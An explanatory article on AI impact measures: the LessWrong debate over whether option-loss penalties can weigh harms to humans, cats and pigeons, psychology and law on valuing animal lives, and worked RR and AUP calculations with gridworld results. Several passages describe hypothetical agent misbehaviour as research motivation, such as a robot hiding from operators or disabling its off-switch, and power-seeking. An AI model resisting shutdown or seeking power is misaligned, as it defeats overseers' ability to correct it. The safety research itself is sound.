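# Can impact measures weigh harms to people, pets and wildlife without knowing what those things are?

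## The dispute and the concepts it rests on

An impact measure quantifies how much an AI agent's action changes the agent's surroundings. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward so that the agent does its task without disturbing more than the task requires. The best-known impact measures penalize the agent for each option it loses, either a situation it can no longer bring about or a goal it can no longer pursue. They use no information about what the affected objects are.

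Koen Holtman, a researcher in Eindhoven, proposed a case that tests this idea. A mobile agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI, the hypothetical ability to handle more or less any task) must choose between driving over one human, P pigeons, or C cats. Holtman wrote that people have very particular ideas about how they value these lives, and would expect the agent's impact measure to reflect those ideas reasonably well. Because he left P and C open, the measure has to both rank the three kinds of victim correctly and set how many pigeons count as much as a cat, and how many cats as much as a person. The question is whether a count of lost options can do this.

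Holtman asked this in a comment on a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, wrote the post under her forum name, Vika. It was about a technical choice in the design of impact measures, and the dispute about people and pigeons arose from one of its examples.

### Side effects and the three parts of a penalty

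In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, the designer describes the world as a set of states. Each state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase in the hallway is whole. At each step the agent takes an action, the world enters a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number the designer has tied to the task. Training favors the behavior that collects the most reward over time. If the reward does not depend on the vase, breaking the vase does not itself lower the reward.

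Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the standard illustration. A robot has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot walks through it. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the task did not require, since the robot could have gone around at the cost of a little time. A robot that makes an omelette also breaks something, but it cannot do its job otherwise, so the broken eggs are an intended effect. Both changes are irreversible, and a flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. At each step the agent receives

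r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the resulting state. The other three symbols are the parts of the impact measure. The baseline s′ₜ₊₁ is the state used for comparison with sₜ₊₁. The deviation measure d turns the difference between these two states into a number, and the scale β sets how heavily that number counts against the task reward.

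Some invented figures show how the scale β affects what the robots do. Suppose the first robot loses 1 point of reward by going around the vase, the second earns 50 for finishing an omelette, and d is 0.2 for both a broken vase and the broken eggs. With β at 10, the penalty for each breakage is 2 points, so the first robot takes the detour and the second still cooks. With β at 1, the penalty is only 0.2, less than the point lost by taking the detour, so the first robot breaks the vase. With β at 300, the penalty is 60, more than the omelette earns, so the second robot doesn't cook.

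The obvious baseline is the state in which the agent started, but the world also changes by itself. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a hungry customer at a conveyor-belt restaurant is about to eat a dish of sushi. Compared with the starting state, the eaten sushi is an irreversible loss, so the agent has a reason to snatch the dish off the belt. A second candidate is the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing from the beginning. This removes the reason to interfere, since the customer would have eaten anyway, but it can create another bad incentive. If the task is to rescue a vase from a belt that would have carried it to its destruction, the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase is smashed in the baseline. The third candidate, the stepwise inaction baseline, compares each action only with doing nothing at that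 step. The agent is then penalized once for each change, when it happens, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

Krakovna's 2020 post described a flaw in this third choice, using the example that started the argument. An agent has to drive along a straight road. Once it accelerates, the car keeps its speed if the agent does nothing. Ahead is a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. To catch delayed effects, the penalty for accelerating includes a forecast of what will happen if the agent does nothing afterwards, and that forecast contains the collision. The agent is therefore penalized for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later hits anyone. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so letting it happen adds no further penalty, while braking would probably add one. Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never set off avoids this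 flaw, because the pedestrian is alive in that world and stopping therefore reduces the penalty.

The rest of the dispute is about the deviation measure, for which there were two candidates. Relative reachability (RR), from Krakovna and colleagues, measures how much harder each state has become to reach than under the baseline, then averages this over all states. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that nobody has asked it to pursue. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner recalled the idea behind AUP, which was that an agent that preserves its ability to do a range of different things might serve people well in the end even if it doesn't know the goal they really have in mind.

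### The exchange under Krakovna's post

Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on low-impact AI some years before, opened with a single sentence. In his view the pedestrian example showed why impact measures need "more semantic structure": a living pedestrian who becomes a dead one is bad, whereas a pigeon on the road that becomes a pigeon in flight is fine. His pigeon comes to no harm. The car startles it and it flies off. Both events change the world, and Armstrong's point was that one has to know what the change means before one can tell which of them matters. (He pressed a related objection elsewhere with a bucket of water that may or may not be dear to somebody.)

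Krakovna disagreed, answering that the example was about baselines, and that a good baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up, whether on a pedestrian or a pigeon. The deviation measure should tell the two apart, and she thought that RR and AUP already do, because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options than making the pigeon fly. On this view, the difference in meaning that Armstrong saw is reflected in the size of the impact, which an agent can compute without being told what a pedestrian is.

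Holtman joined the discussion in response to this reply. He wrote that he had expected a more modest claim, that semantic structure is a legitimate approach and perhaps necessary for some values, but that the aim of this line of research is to see how far one can get without it. Instead, the reply seemed to him to imply that nobody would ever need it. He then gave his example of a human, cats and pigeons, and asked whether Krakovna really meant that one could capture all that detail by tuning constants in terms that calculate "loss of options by driving over X". The pigeons die in this example, unlike in Armstrong's version, so it no longer contrasts a death with a harmless fright.

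Holtman had built a penalty of this kind himself, in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020). In his simulated car factory, an agent earns reward by making petrol cars, and its machinery for electric cars will break permanently at the tenth step unless it pauses for maintenance at the third. The agent plans as though its orders will never change, so it skips the maintenance, and when people later ask for electric cars it soon cannot make any. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points that applies if the value the agent could achieve with electric cars as its goal drops below 5, and the agent then did the maintenance. He also gave a general form of the penalty, which sums such penalties over a large set of possible goals. It closely resembles AUP, and he remarked on the resemblance, but he wanted to keep the agent's own sensors and actuators flexible, not necessarily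 to protect its surroundings. In the same paper he imagines a simpler remedy for harm to a particular animal, in which a person uses the terminal that updates the agent's goals to tell it "Never again take a shortcut by driving over the cat".

Turner answered that impact measures are meant to do at least two things. One is to stop catastrophic power-seeking, in which a highly capable agent gathers resources and control that people cannot take back. The other is to penalize ordinary undesirable side effects, such as breaking vases or running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He focused mostly on power-seeking because he thought that, at least for a superhuman agent, work on side effects was a lost cause unless power-seeking was solved. If power-seeking has a clean solution, he expected that solution to need no semantic structure. He also thought one could get "a long ways" on side effects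 without explicit semantic structure, but he agreed that solving them fully would require some, for two reasons. Certain effects depend on values, as with the pigeons and cats. Others happen too far away to reduce the agent's own options, so a vase that breaks on the other side of the planet will never show up in the calculation.

Holtman agreed that stopping power-seeking should take less semantic structure. But he thought a desire for power leads to catastrophe mainly when at least two power-seekers meet whose goals do not fully coincide, so he wanted models that could contain more than one player. Turner replied that the agent should not need to account for other agents' power directly, since the minimal design only has to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself, although he was by then thinking about settings with many players. Holtman explained that the richer model was for the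 researchers, who may need it to define what they want and to measure whether they have it, even if the agent's own reward function leaves it out. In his own work, he had needed to extend his model of the world beyond what the reward function required in order to prove a property about who controls an agent's future reward function.

Krakovna replied that the pedestrian example does not show a need for semantic structure, but that she had not meant it is never needed. She wanted to use as little of it as possible, but agreed it was "unlikely we can get away without it". She hoped the agent could learn the structure without explicit human input, for instance by observing how people have arranged the world. A method by Rohin Shah and colleagues already did something similar by assuming that the state in which an agent starts reflects human preferences. The deviation measure could then use what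 Krakovna's agent learned to weight different states or goals, including states in which pigeons or cats are alive. Two years earlier, Krakovna and colleagues had already noted that people often value the reachability of some states much more than others, and had suggested adding a weight for each state to relative reachability, possibly based on human feedback.

Holtman welcomed this, and thought their intuitions might be closer than the earlier comments had suggested. But he did not accept that learned structure avoids the need to put meaning in, because somebody still has to specify in the agent's reward function what counts as bad impact. Suppose the designer defines bad impact as whatever makes the owner press a do-not-like button. Holtman called this metric "incredibly rich" in semantic structure, even though it is a single bit, because each press draws on everything the owner knows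 and feels about what happened. He took the same view of a metric based on keeping the world not too different from the one that already exists. Such a metric carries little meaning in a toy world, but the real world is full of things people have made, kept alive and put where they want them.

### What the parties meant by "semantic structure" and "model-free"

Holtman noticed during the exchange that the answer depends on what one counts as semantic structure, and the participants used the phrase in different ways. It can mean object categories, as when the agent's description of the world distinguishes pedestrians from pigeons. It can mean value weights, numbers that make a lost pedestrian count for more than a lost pigeon. It can also cover any choice of representation or signal through which human knowledge enters the penalty, as in Holtman's remarks about the button.

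An impact measure can have categories or differing weights without having both. A car may label every pigeon and pedestrian correctly and still penalize harm to either equally. An owner's button presses may steer an agent away from cats even if its software has no explicit category for them. Armstrong's remark calls for both, since the agent has to recognize the pedestrian and rate the death as bad. Turner was talking about weights when he called the comparison between pigeons and cats value-dependent. Krakovna's proposal involved both, since what the agent learned by observing the world was to inform the weights. Under Holtman's broadest use of the term, almost every impact measure has semantic structure, because someone has chosen what a state records.

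"Model-free" caused less trouble in the thread, but it can easily mislead a reader who knows reinforcement learning. Holtman put the term in quotation marks and used it for penalties that contain no knowledge of what objects are. In reinforcement learning, it usually describes agents that learn which actions lead to reward without building a model of how the world changes. The usual example is Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Holtman follows this ordinary usage in his paper. A system can be model-free in one sense but not in the other. Krakovna and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent with a penalty that was model-free in the sense Holtman used in the thread, but they computed the baseline with a perfect model of the environment and left "model-free computation of the baseline" to future work. Conversely, a Q-learning agent that loses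 a thousand points whenever it hits something labeled "cat" would be model-free in the ordinary sense but not in the sense Holtman used in the thread.

### What they agreed on and what stayed open

Nobody who stayed in the conversation expected a measure that only counts lost options to reproduce everything people feel about humans, cats and pigeons. Turner said so about cats and pigeons, and Krakovna said so about impact measures in general, but both still hoped to add little structure to the measure. Turner and Holtman also agreed that limiting an agent's power-seeking takes less added structure than making it drive considerately.

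The participants did not settle how much counting options alone can do without added structure. Holtman had described his intuition about this as in "complete disagreement" with Krakovna's and Turner's, and after the clarifications he still suspected that he and Turner differed. They also did not settle whether an agent could learn the missing structure by observing the world, as Krakovna hoped, or whether any such scheme only moves the human contribution somewhere less visible. Turner and Holtman left open whether the analysis has to include the power of other agents. Krakovna never withdrew her original claim that a pedestrian's death removes more options than a pigeon's flight, but Armstrong did not return to it, and nobody in the thread tried to count the options.

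## How people weigh harms to humans, pets and wild animals

Psychologists have measured some of the views about people and animals that Holtman wanted a penalty to reflect, and lawmakers have written a few of them into law. The largest study uses nearly the same scenario as his example, a vehicle that cannot avoid hitting somebody.

### The Moral Machine experiment

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.61 million decisions from website visitors in 233 countries and territories. The site showed a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the visitor clicked on the preferable outcome. The dilemmas came in sets of 13. Two in each set put humans against pets, ten covered age, gender, fitness, social status and the number of lives, and one was random. The software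 also randomly varied which group the car would hit by default, whether one group was in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

This random variation let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered, averaged over the others. For each feature they report a gap, which is how often visitors spared the group that had it minus how often they spared the group that lacked it. The gap for young against old was 0.49. Visitors spared exactly one group in each dilemma, so they must have saved the younger one about three times in four (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49). The gap for humans against pets was the largest of the nine preferences in the study. The humans still died in a fair number of choices, but not all of the visitors who made those choices valued a pet above a person. For example, a visitor who always kept the car on course would have spared the pets whenever they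 stood out of its way.

The result is less useful as a target for Holtman's penalty than the size of the sample suggests. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that both sides of each dilemma about species had the same number of characters, between one and five. Such choices produce a ranking, but they cannot establish how many cats count as much as one person. The only animals were dogs and cats, so the result doesn't cover wildlife.

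Even the ranking does not always place humans above animals. Awad and colleagues scored each of their 20 characters by how often visitors spared it when it appeared alone, compared with an ordinary adult. The cat scored lowest, followed by the criminal and then the dog. These scores do not come from direct choices between a dog and a criminal, but a penalty weighted by them would still favor the dog, and a car using that penalty would need information about a pedestrian's criminal record.

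The preference for humans also varies from place to place. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters by their visitors' choices. Visitors from the "Southern" cluster (Latin American countries, France and some territories with French ties) had a much weaker preference for humans over pets than visitors from elsewhere. Personal background mattered less, since among the 492,921 visitors who filled in a survey, none of age, education, gender, income, politics or religion had a sizable effect on any of the nine preferences. However, the visitors had chosen to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

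The Moral Machine seemed to show that people want cars to kill men rather than women and the poor rather than the rich. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a different format and concluded that this apparent preference for inequality came from forcing people to choose who dies. They studied inequality between humans, not the preference for humans over pets. But any weights based on survey answers might have been different if the question had been different.

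### How much one person counts

Finding how many animals people count as equal to one human requires varying the numbers of each. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021) did this in two studies with 622 participants, made up of children aged five to nine and adults. Participants had to say whom to save when varying numbers of humans and of either dogs or pigs were in danger. The children often saved several dogs rather than one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They valued pigs less than dogs. Adults gave humans more priority than the children did in both studies.

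Many of the children weighed one dog equally with one person, but they weighed a pig differently. Intelligence does not explain the difference very well. In its summary of the research, the Association for Psychological Science pointed out that pigs and dogs are about equally intelligent, while many people in Western societies eat pigs and keep dogs as companions.

The reason people put humans first also matters for the design of a penalty. If they do it because humans have more advanced minds, an agent might estimate an animal's mental abilities and ignore its species. Counting the animal's options might even help, since a creature that can plan and talk can presumably do more than one that cannot. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether more advanced minds explain the preference, in six studies with 2,217 participants in total.

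In one of them, 250 Americans read about humans with mental impairments and about chimpanzees. The researchers stipulated that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all of them could feel pain equally. Participants then decided which of two patients should get a life-saving medicine. Another 253 Americans answered similar questions about enhanced humans and chimpanzees, some of whom had capacities at or above the normal human level. The table gives the share of participants who chose each answer.

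| Study and patients | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired humans: human has higher capacity | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Impaired humans: both higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Impaired humans: both lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Impaired humans: chimpanzee has higher capacity | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Enhanced patients: human has higher capacity | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
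| Enhanced patients: equal capacity | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Enhanced patients: chimpanzee has higher capacity | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Mental capacity affects people's choices. In the study with enhanced patients, support for the human fell from 85.0% to 53.3% when the chimpanzee had the better mind. But even then far more people chose the human than the chimpanzee, and Caviola and colleagues conclude that species membership itself is the main reason people prioritize humans. Participants also gave capacity more weight when choosing between chimpanzees than between humans. In the study with impaired humans, 48.0% preferred the more capable of two chimpanzees, but only 32.4% preferred the more capable of two humans. The scenarios are far-fetched, and some participants may have doubted that the minds were equal. To limit this, the researchers excluded people in the study with impaired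 humans who rated the chimpanzees' minds lower despite the instructions, though the pattern was the same with those people included.

In two later studies in the same paper, many participants thought that all individuals should put their own species first, so that a nonhuman should save its own kind even if a human dies. This view does not directly apply to a machine, which belongs to no species. Other participants treated humans as more valuable no matter who is choosing. Someone who programs a car to put people first could appeal to that second view, or could argue that the car acts for its human owners and should therefore favor their species.

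### Animals compared with one another

To choose between C cats and P pigeons, the agent also needs to rank animals against each other. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The moral standing of animals*, found that people's beliefs about how intelligent and sentient animals are don't fully explain why they value members of some species less than members of others. An accurate estimate of what each animal can think and feel would therefore not be enough to predict how people value them.

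The ranking can also depend on whether people think emotionally or deliberatively. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, studied attitudes to dogs, pigs and two wild species, chimpanzees and elephants. They proposed that people like dogs best when they go by their feelings, but give all four species roughly equal moral status, below that of humans, when they deliberate. The results supported this, as participants distinguished between the animals by likability when thinking emotionally and by moral status when thinking deliberatively. A penalty that favors pets over wildlife might therefore match people's feelings but conflict with their considered view.

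Kozachenko and Piazza (2021), in *How children and adults value different animal lives*, used a wider range of species. They asked children aged six to eleven in what order they would save 19 animals, one of them human, with a limited amount of medicine. Beforehand, the children had rated each animal's intelligence, ability to feel pain, attractiveness, dangerousness and similarity to humans, and judged whether people anywhere eat it and how good its meat would taste. In the Vegan Society's *Is speciesism inevitable?*, one of the researchers reports that the study found some support for the idea that children are less inclined than adults to value animals for what they offer humans. If that is right, an adult's ranking partly reflects how people use an animal, which nobody could work out by studying the animal alone.

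There is less evidence on how personal relationships affect these judgments. Awad and colleagues never told visitors that a character was their spouse or relative. They mention that their own earlier work found no strong effect of such ties, but they add in the paper's manuscript that this work reached only American respondents. This evidence doesn't show how much more drivers mind running over their family's cat than a stranger's cat. The effects of ownership and attachment are easier to see in disputes over the law.

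### Two written rules

Under section 170 of the UK's Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver must stop after an accident that injures another person or damages another vehicle, an animal or roadside property, and must report it in certain cases. The section defines "animal" as horse, cattle, ass, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog, as the motoring organization the AA notes in *Reporting animal collisions 2025* (2025). This leaves out cats, pigeons and all other wild animals. Replying to a petition on the UK Parliament's website, *Require drivers to stop and take cats to the vets* (2025), the government said the species were listed because of their status as working animals, not as pets. An official distinction between animals can therefore rest on their status as working animals, though this one covers drivers' duties after a collision and does not directly rank how bad it is to hit each animal.

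Many owners reject that reasoning. Another petition to the UK Parliament, *Legislate to require drivers to report collisions with cats*, describes cats as "important, loved, valued family members". It collected 189,192 signatures, according to *CatsMatter Calls for Modern Road Laws* (2026), a release by the campaign group CatsMatter that Znewsservice published. The group also disputes the official reason. It estimates that England has about 59,940 working farm cats and 65,109 working sheepdogs, so working status hardly explains why the list includes dogs but not cats. In *Roads*, a written parliamentary answer from May 2026, Lilian Greenwood (2026) ruled out an amendment for the time being. The list still omitted cats in early October 2026, and Members of Parliament were due to debate the petition on October 26.

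Laws elsewhere cover different animals. In Italy, drivers must stop and help after hitting a pet, a farm animal or an animal of a protected species, and since 2021 Hong Kong has required them to stop for cats as well as dogs, according to an earlier CatsMatter release, Znewsservice's *Campaign for Stronger Roadside Animal Protections Passes 60,000 Signature Milestone* (2026). The Italian rule depends partly on conservation status, which often reflects how rare a species is, so it can treat two birds of the same size on the same road differently. An agent that identifies both birds correctly still has to learn which of them the law protects.

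The German rule for automated vehicles is much simpler. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the federal transport minister, published 20 ethical rules. Rule 7 gives human life top priority when a hazardous situation can't be avoided, and requires designers to program vehicles to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The rule doesn't distinguish between a cat and a pigeon, and it sets no number of animals that would outweigh a person.

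A penalty that adds up weighted losses can't easily represent this kind of priority. Suppose a person has a weight of 1,000 and a cat a weight of 1. Then 1,001 cats outweigh the person. If the person's weight is raised to a billion, no realistic number of cats would outweigh the person, but every small risk to people is magnified too. A one-in-a-million chance of killing someone then adds the same penalty as the certain death of 1,000 cats (10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000), and the car may minimize its penalty by never driving. The commission avoided this problem by limiting rule 7 to unavoidable hazards and by accepting some residual risk from automated driving if it reduces harm overall. A designer could copy the priority more directly by having the car compare injuries to people first and consider animals only to break a tie, instead of subtracting a single weighted sum from the reward.

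### Choices and considered judgments

The German rules also conflict with what people chose in the Moral Machine. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, but visitors to the website saved the young far more often than the old. A designer who takes weights from their choices therefore breaks the rule.

People's own choices can also differ from what they think is right. In one of their two studies, Wilks and colleagues asked children whom a character "who always does the right thing" would save. The children were somewhat more likely to put humans before dogs or pigs than when they answered for themselves, though still less likely than adults. The researchers suggested that the children's personal preferences may differ from what they believe is right, or from what they think adults believe. An agent that learned from the children's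 own choices would give animals more weight than one that learned from their answers about the character.

Philosophers also disagree about whether adults are justified in giving humans priority. Some call this priority speciesism and consider it as indefensible as racism or sexism. Its defenders point to self-consciousness, moral agency and the deep relationships people form with each other. Caviola and colleagues do not think psychology can settle the dispute, but they note that the case for putting humans first may weaken if the preference is based on something philosophers consider morally irrelevant. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) also considers whether findings about the origins of such intuitions could debunk them. This is a practical problem for designers, because a penalty fitted to people's present choices would reproduce the preference whether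 or not they would still defend it after hearing the arguments.

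## How option-loss penalties are computed and what they have achieved

Krakovna's reply to Armstrong relied on the idea that hitting a pedestrian removes more options than scaring a pigeon. To apply this idea, an agent needs a way to count options. Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) each provide a way to do this, and researchers tested both in small simulated worlds between 2018 and 2020.

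### Relative reachability

RR counts states. It builds on a measure of how easily the agent can get from its present state x to some other state y, which Krakovna and colleagues call reachability:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps from x to y, and E averages over chance outcomes. The max means the agent takes its best route. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and lower values make distant states count for less. With γ at 0.9, reachability is 1 for the agent's present state, 0.9 for a state one step away, 0.81 for a state two steps away, and 0 for a state the agent can never reach. With γ at 1, the length of the route doesn't matter, and R is the chance that the agent can reach y at all.

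A simpler penalty would use only one of these numbers and charge the agent for how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues call this measure unreachability. Its weakness is that any irreversible act puts the baseline state out of reach, so the penalty jumps to its maximum whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. An agent whose task forces it to break one thing then has no reason to spare the rest. RR looks at every state instead:

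d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. For each state s, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline state s′ₜ, subtracts its reachability from the actual state sₜ, and keeps the difference only if it is positive. The average of these losses is the deviation measure d. As before, the designer multiplies d by the scale β and subtracts the result from the task reward.

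Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, where the agent can do nothing but break them. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. With both vases whole and γ at 1, the agent can reach all four. Once it has broken one vase, it can reach only two, so d is 1/2. If it breaks the other vase too, it can reach only one, and d rises to 3/4.

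For rooms with more vases, the same arithmetic gives d = 1 − (1/2)ᵏ after k vases are broken, which is 7/8 for three vases and 0.999 for ten. The RR penalty therefore rises with each broken vase, but each adds only half as much as the one before, because breaking it halves a set of options that the agent has already reduced. Breaking ten vases gets only about twice the penalty of breaking one, which understates the loss to a shopkeeper.

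### Attainable utility preservation

AUP counts goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, and for each goal i the agent estimates a Q-value, Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total discounted reward the agent could collect on that goal if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued the goal as well as it could. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, compare each Q-value with the one for doing nothing, which they write as ∅:

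Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here R is the task reward, not reachability, and λ has the same role as β in RR. Dividing the penalty by the scale removes the effect of arbitrary units, since doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both.

The auxiliary goals need not include the goal that the designer should have given the agent. Turner and colleagues expect the agent's abilities to achieve different goals to be correlated, so an act that badly damages its prospects for many goals will probably damage them for the right goal too. Paint all over a factory floor, for example, would hinder almost anything one might want to do there. RR is close to a special case of this scheme. If the auxiliary set contains one goal per state, and each goal gives 1 point for being in its state, both penalties are computed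 from the same values as long as the agent cannot return to a state within an episode. In their standard forms, both penalties give every state or every goal the same weight.

RR ignores any state that has become easier to reach, while AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. AUP can therefore penalize a robot for becoming better at useful things, which nobody minds in itself. Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains with a case about shutdown. Suppose a factory robot foresees that its operators will switch it off unless it hides. Once switched off, it can't pursue any goal, so hiding raises its Q-value for nearly every auxiliary goal compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, because the robot loses nothing by hiding, but a penalty on all changes could be large.

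Even here, the penalty on gains can be too small if it compares Q-values right after the robot acts. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step with the power on, and the robot could still disable its off-switch one step later. The Q-value for doing nothing now already includes the points the robot would get by disabling the switch next, so the penalty for disabling it at once is only 1. If the comparison were with an actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points at the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. They therefore simulate several steps of inaction after each choice and compare the Q-values at the end, when the robot either has power or doesn't.

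Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making desirable changes more than penalizing only losses would. For example, a robot that clears a landslide off a road makes many things possible, and AUP counts that as impact too. Either measure can penalize or ignore gains, and Krakovna and colleagues tried all four combinations.

### The vase in a world of four states

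A small example illustrates both formulas. A robot must get from the left side of a hallway to the right, and a vase stands in the middle. The robot can wait, walk through the middle (which breaks the vase if it is still whole), or walk around. Both routes take one step, to keep the number of states down. Arriving on the right earns 5 points of reward, and taking the detour subtracts 1. The world has four states, since the robot is on the left or the right and the vase is whole or broken.

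For RR, the baseline is the robot waiting on the left with the vase whole. The table gives the reachability of each state after each choice, with γ = 0.9.

| State to reach | After waiting (baseline) | After walking through | After walking around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, vase whole | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right, vase whole | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right, vase broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
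| Average loss (d) | 0 | 0.475 | 0.0475 |

Walking through permanently puts the two states with a whole vase out of reach, so their reachability falls by 1 and 0.9. The states with a broken vase become easier to reach, but RR counts only losses, so d is 1.9/4 = 0.475. Walking around leaves the robot a step further from two of the states, which lowers their reachability by only 0.1 and 0.09, so d is a tenth as large. With β at 10, the robot gets 5 − 4.75 = 0.25 points for walking through and 5 − 1 − 0.475 = 3.525 for walking around. It takes the detour for any β between about 2.3 and 84. With a lower β it breaks the vase, and with a higher one it stays where it is.

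AUP needs auxiliary goals, and this example uses three. Each gives 1 point for every step on which its condition holds: the vase is whole, the vase is broken, or the robot is on the left. With γ at 0.9, a condition that holds now and forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. The entries below are Q-values.

| Auxiliary goal | Wait | Walk through | Walk around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase is whole | 10 | 1 | 10 |
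| Vase is broken | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Robot is on the left | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Penalty (sum of changes) | 0 | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| Penalty / scale (28.1) | 0 | 0.384 | 0.032 |

Most of the penalty for walking through comes from the goal of a whole vase, whose value drops from 10 to 1. The goal of a broken vase contributes a gain of 0.9, which AUP also penalizes. With λ at 10, the robot gets about 1.16 points for walking through and 3.68 for walking around, so it again takes the detour.

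Neither calculation uses the fact that the object is a vase, so any object that the robot can ruin in one step and never repair would produce the same numbers. The results do depend on how the designer describes the world. If the state left out the vase's condition, the only difference the robot could detect between the two routes would be the detour's extra length, and it would walk through the middle.

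### The first gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested RR in gridworlds, small simulated grids where an agent moves one square at a time. In the Box world, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point per move. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right. Even the push to the right is strictly irreversible, because the agent can push the box back but then ends up on the other side of it. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum on both paths, and an agent with that penalty took the shorter one. Pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it to the right, so an agent with RR took the longer path. On a scale where 0 is the unsafe behavior and 1 is the best possible, agents with no penalty or the unreachability penalty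 scored 0, and agents with RR or an AUP-style measure scored close to 1.

Krakovna and colleagues used the sushi restaurant environment to compare baselines. The agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it took the sushi away. With no penalty, it mostly left the sushi alone and scored 0.8. Under RR with the starting state as the baseline, it always took the sushi away and scored 0. With either inaction baseline, it scored close to 1. In a third environment, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt. Discounted RR with the inaction baseline led it to put the vase back afterwards, but with the stepwise baseline it did not.

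These results are averages over 20 runs for each penalty. For each penalty and each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that gave the best performance, which helped the penalties. They measured performance partly by whether the agent had behaved safely, which they could observe but the agent could not. The tests show that some value of β produces the right behavior in each world, but not that a designer who had never thought about boxes in corners would have found that value.

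Turner and colleagues built five worlds for AUP, each with one side effect to avoid. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner (Options), bumping into a pacing person (Damage), disabling its own off-switch (Correction), or stopping a pallet on its way to a person (Interference). In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a belt without putting it back (Offset). For each trial they generated 30 auxiliary goals by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about what counts as a side effect.

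The agents with a perfect model of the world planned nine steps ahead. Turner and colleagues also removed AUP's features one at a time to see which mattered.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
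| AUP counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| RR | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

RR's failure in two worlds does not show that counting goals works better than counting states, because the RR agent also used the inaction baseline and charged only for losses. AUP failed the same two worlds when Turner and colleagues gave it those features separately. They expected RR to pass all five worlds with their baseline and treatment of gains. Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that both measures worked with the stepwise baseline in the sushi, vase and box worlds.

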